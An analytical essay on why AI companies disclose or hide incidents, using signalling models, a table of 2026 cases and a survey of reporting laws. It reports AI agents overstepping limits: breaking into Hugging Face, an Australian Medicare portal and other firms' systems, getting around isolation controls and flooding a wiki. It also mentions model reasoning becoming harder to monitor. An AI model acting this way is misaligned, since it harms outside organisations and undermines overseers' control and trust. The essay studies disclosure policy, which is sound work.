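Delaying public disclosure sometimes protects the victim. If the public learns about a weakness in a website before its owner has fixed it, other attackers can use it. The owner should still hear about it immediately.

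### What outsiders should infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a company reveals bad news by keeping quiet. Suppose five companies have tested their models and got safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which they can publish and prove at no cost. If they all stay silent, customers expect an average score of 3, so the company with a 5 gains by publishing. Customers then expect 2.5 from the others, so the companies with a 4 and a 3 publish too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the company with a 2 publishes, and everyone can work out that the last company scored 1.

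CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument. It works only if customers know that every company has a score. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) studies why managers withhold information that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. In Dye's model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so a manager can hide bad news by staying silent.

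Here is an example with AI models. Suppose that 30 percent of models have a serious hazard, and that companies have conclusive evidence about 60 percent of models, whether hazardous or safe. Companies publish the evidence when it is good and otherwise say nothing. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Hazardous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| The company has conclusive evidence | 180 | 420 |
| The company doesn't know | 120 | 280 |

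Outsiders hear good news about 420 models and nothing about the other 580, of which 300 are hazardous. An outsider who hears nothing about a model should therefore put the chance that it is hazardous at 300/580, or about 52 percent. If *h* is the share of all models that are hazardous and *q* is the share for which companies have evidence, this chance is *h*/(1 − *q*(1 − *h*)).

Silence therefore raises the estimated chance of a hazard from 30 to 52 percent. Admitting a hazard would raise it to 100 percent, so a company that knows of one still does better by hiding it.

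Companies that really don't know whether their models are hazardous lose out. Their models have a 30 percent chance of a hazard, but outsiders assume 52 percent because they can't tell these companies from the ones that are hiding something. An honest company with nothing to report therefore has a selfish reason to want a disclosure law, or an outside auditor who can confirm that it has found nothing.

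A company's silence counts more heavily against it as testing improves. If companies had evidence about 90 percent of models, the estimate after silence would rise to about 81 percent. This gives companies an incentive to persuade people that their tests are inconclusive. They may also avoid running a test if outsiders would find out about it and expect to hear the result.

So far nobody in the example has discovered a hidden hazard. Suppose that a company's loss equals the percentage chance that outsiders give to a hazard, so that it loses 100 if it admits one and 52 if it stays silent. Suppose also that a quarter of hidden hazards are discovered, and that the company then loses the full 100 plus a penalty for concealment. The average loss from hiding a hazard is (0.75 × 52) + 0.25 × (100 + penalty), so admitting it is better for the company only if the penalty is more than 144. If half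 of hidden hazards are discovered, the penalty only has to be more than 48.

### Five cases from 2026

In 2026 the agents of four large developers broke into other organisations' computers. This table compares when each company learned of an intrusion with when other people did:

| Case | Event | Company learned of it | Company's public statement | Who made it public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
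| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 18–19 | July 21 | Hugging Face, July 16 |
| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | About September 24 | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Meta, one organisation | Not announced | Probably late July | August 5 | The Information |
| Google, three companies | May | End of July | September 18 | The Wall Street Journal |

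Anthropic was the only company in the table that disclosed its incident before anyone else did. But the table can include only incidents that somebody revealed. It leaves out any intrusion that a company found and successfully hid, so it can't show how often companies conceal what they find.

OpenAI learned partly from Hugging Face that its AI agent had hacked the company. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that "an autonomous AI agent system" had hacked it. OpenAI's employees found evidence in their logs that weekend, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*, which relays reporting by Reuters. The two companies first spoke about the attack on or around July 20, and OpenAI told the public the next day. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which carries the original Reuters report, notes that OpenAI complained of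 "several inaccuracies" but didn't respond when asked to describe them.

OpenAI noticed the attack late but disclosed it soon afterward. It took much longer to disclose the Medicare intrusion. Its agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, on June 18 US time (June 19 in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on documents that a minister gave to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, but the company didn't email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until September 10. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours.

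The likelihood of a leak may help explain the difference. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the FBI, so OpenAI had little hope of keeping its part secret for long. In Australia, nobody had noticed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

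But OpenAI did send the email, which a company that cared only about avoiding blame might not have done. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. That would justify leaving details out of an early warning, but a company can tell an agency that something has happened and send the details later. Kwon conceded this at a parliamentary hearing on October 6, saying it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

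Australian officials were also slow to disclose the breach. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the email for nine days, and the public didn't hear for about two weeks. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. He had a better excuse than OpenAI, since his team was checking the report and making repairs. Still, his plan shows that a company isn't always the only party that wants to keep an incident quiet.

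Anthropic is the best example of a company disclosing a problem that others weren't about to discover. It started reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and checked 141,006 test runs. It found the three incidents the next day, tried to contact all three victims on July 27, and published on July 30. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. These dates come from Anthropic, but it said it was arranging for the testing non-profit METR to review the case with access to all the transcripts.

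Anthropic was still slow to find out. Its earliest incident dated from April, but for about three months it had nothing to disclose because it hadn't looked. Outsiders couldn't have known at the time whether Anthropic was unaware of the incident or concealing it.

### How the disclosures followed one another

Each disclosure made the next more likely. OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic named Irregular, an outside firm that had run the tests in which Anthropic's models escaped. Irregular told all the affected laboratories about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). According to Hamit's *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026), OpenAI disclosed an incident involving Irregular on August 4, separate from the Hugging Face attack. Meta confirmed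 its case the next day, after The Information had reported it, and promised a full retrospective.

This resembles the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described, because a company that stays silent looks worse once others have disclosed. Outsiders could also better guess what the remaining companies might know by asking which of them had used Irregular. But journalists had to finish the process. By the time Google confirmed its case in September, it was one of the few AI laboratories that hadn't disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

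Google said that its AI model's intrusions into three companies hadn't warranted an announcement because they caused no harm. It compared them to a "bug bounty", a scheme in which a company pays people who find flaws in its security. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports this, citing The Wall Street Journal. The comparison is poor, because companies that offer bug bounties invite people to test their systems, and these three had invited nobody. Google did notify the authorities, a spokesperson said in Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

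Google also said that its model "acted appropriately", because it had stopped each time it realised that a system was real. If Google believed this, it had good news, which the simple model of disclosure predicts it would publish. But it may have expected others to disagree. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, did disagree, saying that models were going out of bounds and carrying out real cyberattacks. A company that can't predict whether its audience will be reassured or alarmed may find silence safer, even if it thinks it has nothing to hide.

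### What system cards volunteer

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. These documents include some unfavorable findings. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), for example, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

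A company that says its model could help dangerous people is disclosing bad news, but not everyone will read it that way. A customer may conclude that the model is also good at ordinary science and programming, so the admission can help sales even as it worries a regulator.

OpenAI has admitted that, in its tests, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before, as Fortune (2026) reports. This is better evidence of candour than an announcement that a model is dangerously capable, because it has less commercial appeal. Hardly anyone would buy a model because its maker finds it harder to monitor.

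System cards are less useful for reporting incidents, because developers publish them when they release a model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model was mainly responsible for the attack. If a company never releases such a model, it may never write a system card for it. If it does, outsiders would learn about an incident only at release, possibly months later, though other laboratories could use the warning immediately.

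In September, OpenAI acknowledged that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and that it had often waited until it could combine several cases or put them in a system card, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Shortly before, outside researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

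On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which contains a voluntary procedure and reports on six other cases. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI had discovered one case on August 9, 38 days before publication, and another on July 9, 69 days before. It had known about several others since May 25, 114 days before.

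Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It sets no fixed time for complex cases, including those where it may have to notify someone outside the company.

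An incident like the Medicare intrusion would probably go on the third track, so OpenAI may have no deadline for disclosing cases that have a victim. This is partly justified, because these cases take longer to investigate and the victim may need time for repairs. But OpenAI could set a short deadline for telling the victim and a longer one for telling everyone else. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company now notifies affected parties immediately. Adding this practice to the written procedure would largely solve the problem.

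OpenAI also warned that its six reports don't show how often its models misbehave. Anthropic gave a better idea of frequency in July, when it reported three incidents involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That figure applies only to a particular kind of test, but it lets outsiders check later whether the problem is getting worse.

### What reporting laws require

In California, SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from the theft of a model or loss of control over it. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur during a test designed to provoke it.

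No injuries have been reported from the 2026 intrusions. After the news about the wiki, Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events". That is probably true of most of the intrusions too. The Hugging Face attack is more debatable, because OpenAI's models circumvented controls meant to isolate them, and a regulator might argue that this met the part of the definition about deception.

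A company that must report an incident doesn't necessarily have to tell the public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. This makes it easier for a company to be frank with the state, and keeps dangerous details from people who might misuse them. But a customer, or an organisation whose website an AI agent has broken into, may learn nothing from the report.

New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to report safety incidents to the state. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), so it did not require developers to report any of the cases in the table when they happened.

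The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. A code of practice that OpenAI signed adds details, including deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category. An incident can therefore be an important warning about how models behave without causing enough harm for the law to cover it.

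Companies organise their work around such laws. OpenAI wrote its public *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet specific regulatory obligations, separately from its broader safety framework. It describes how the company detects and investigates critical safety incidents and reports them externally. An engineer who finds something that meets the legal definition can therefore start an official process. If it falls just outside the definition, she has to rely on her company's goodwill or on whatever protection the law gives her as a whistleblower.

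Australia's government is considering going further by making it mandatory to report cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome this. A company can sincerely support such a rule and also benefit from it. When reporting is voluntary, an honest company looks worse than a rival that hides its incidents, and an effective law would remove that disadvantage by making both report. OpenAI might also hope to influence how an incident is defined.

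A duty to report can backfire if it gives companies a reason not to look for hazards. In the earlier example, companies know about 180 of the 300 hazards, and outsiders would learn about all 180 if a law made companies publish everything they knew. But if companies responded by testing less, so that they had evidence about only 20 percent of models, outsiders would learn about only 60. A law therefore also needs to require companies to search, for example by keeping records of what their agents do and reviewing them within a fixed time.

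Searching for misbehaviour is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50,000 terabytes of data, and that it had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. The company had a strong motive to search after the Hugging Face attack, but a laboratory that hadn't yet had a public scandal might be reluctant to spend so much.

### Whether hostile criticism makes candour costlier

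Suppose that critics attack any company publicly known to have a hazard, which adds 20 to its costs whether it admits the hazard or someone else exposes it. The cost of admitting the hazard rises from 100 to 120. If a quarter of concealed hazards are exposed, the penalty for concealment must exceed 204 to make disclosure the less expensive choice, compared with 144 without the criticism. Criticism discourages disclosure in this case because the company may avoid it by staying quiet.

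But hostile critics may also uncover more secrets. If they raise the share that comes out to 40 percent, a penalty above 102 is enough, and companies have more reason to be honest than they did before the criticism started. The effect therefore depends on whether critics mostly punish disclosure or mostly expose what companies hide.

The Medicare case might discourage other companies from admitting to incidents. OpenAI volunteered information that Australia might never have discovered, and the government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the company had committed a crime. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", though Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that he also described its impact as relatively minor.

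Much of the anger, however, was about how OpenAI had told the government. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken "way too long" and had written to a public mailbox. OpenAI could have avoided those criticisms by calling the agency in August. It would still have had to answer for the intrusion, which is fair, because prompt disclosure doesn't repair the damage or settle whether someone broke the law.

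Google's experience suggests that staying silent also carries risks. A headline in TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* stressed that Google had "kept it quiet for months", although by its own account it had known for about seven weeks. By contrast, Washenko (2026) responded fairly mildly to OpenAI's detailed report on the Hugging Face attack in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, welcoming the transparency but adding that real trust in the company's people would be better.

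Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own nine days after OpenAI's admission drew worldwide attention, so the reaction to OpenAI evidently didn't deter it. Google had seen the response to three competitors by early August and still waited until a newspaper called. Anthropic and Google differ in too many ways for anyone to credit or blame the critics for when each company disclosed. Anthropic sells itself partly on its reputation for safety, so it may gain more from candour and lose more if someone catches it hiding something.

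The clearest change came at OpenAI, which promised a reporting procedure the day after outside researchers published what they had found on the wiki, and produced it 11 days later. The company says it wants outsiders to be able to examine the evidence, and it may well have been planning a procedure already. But the timing is hard to reconcile with the claim that criticism only makes companies more secretive. The criticism pushed at least one company to promise more openness, though OpenAI still decides which cases to publish.

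A better test would compare the incidents a company reports with those an independent reviewer finds in its records, both before and after a burst of criticism. If the reviewer found as many incidents after the criticism as before but the company reported fewer, that would be evidence that the criticism had made the company less candid. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let in could count the incidents, provided the companies let them publish the results.
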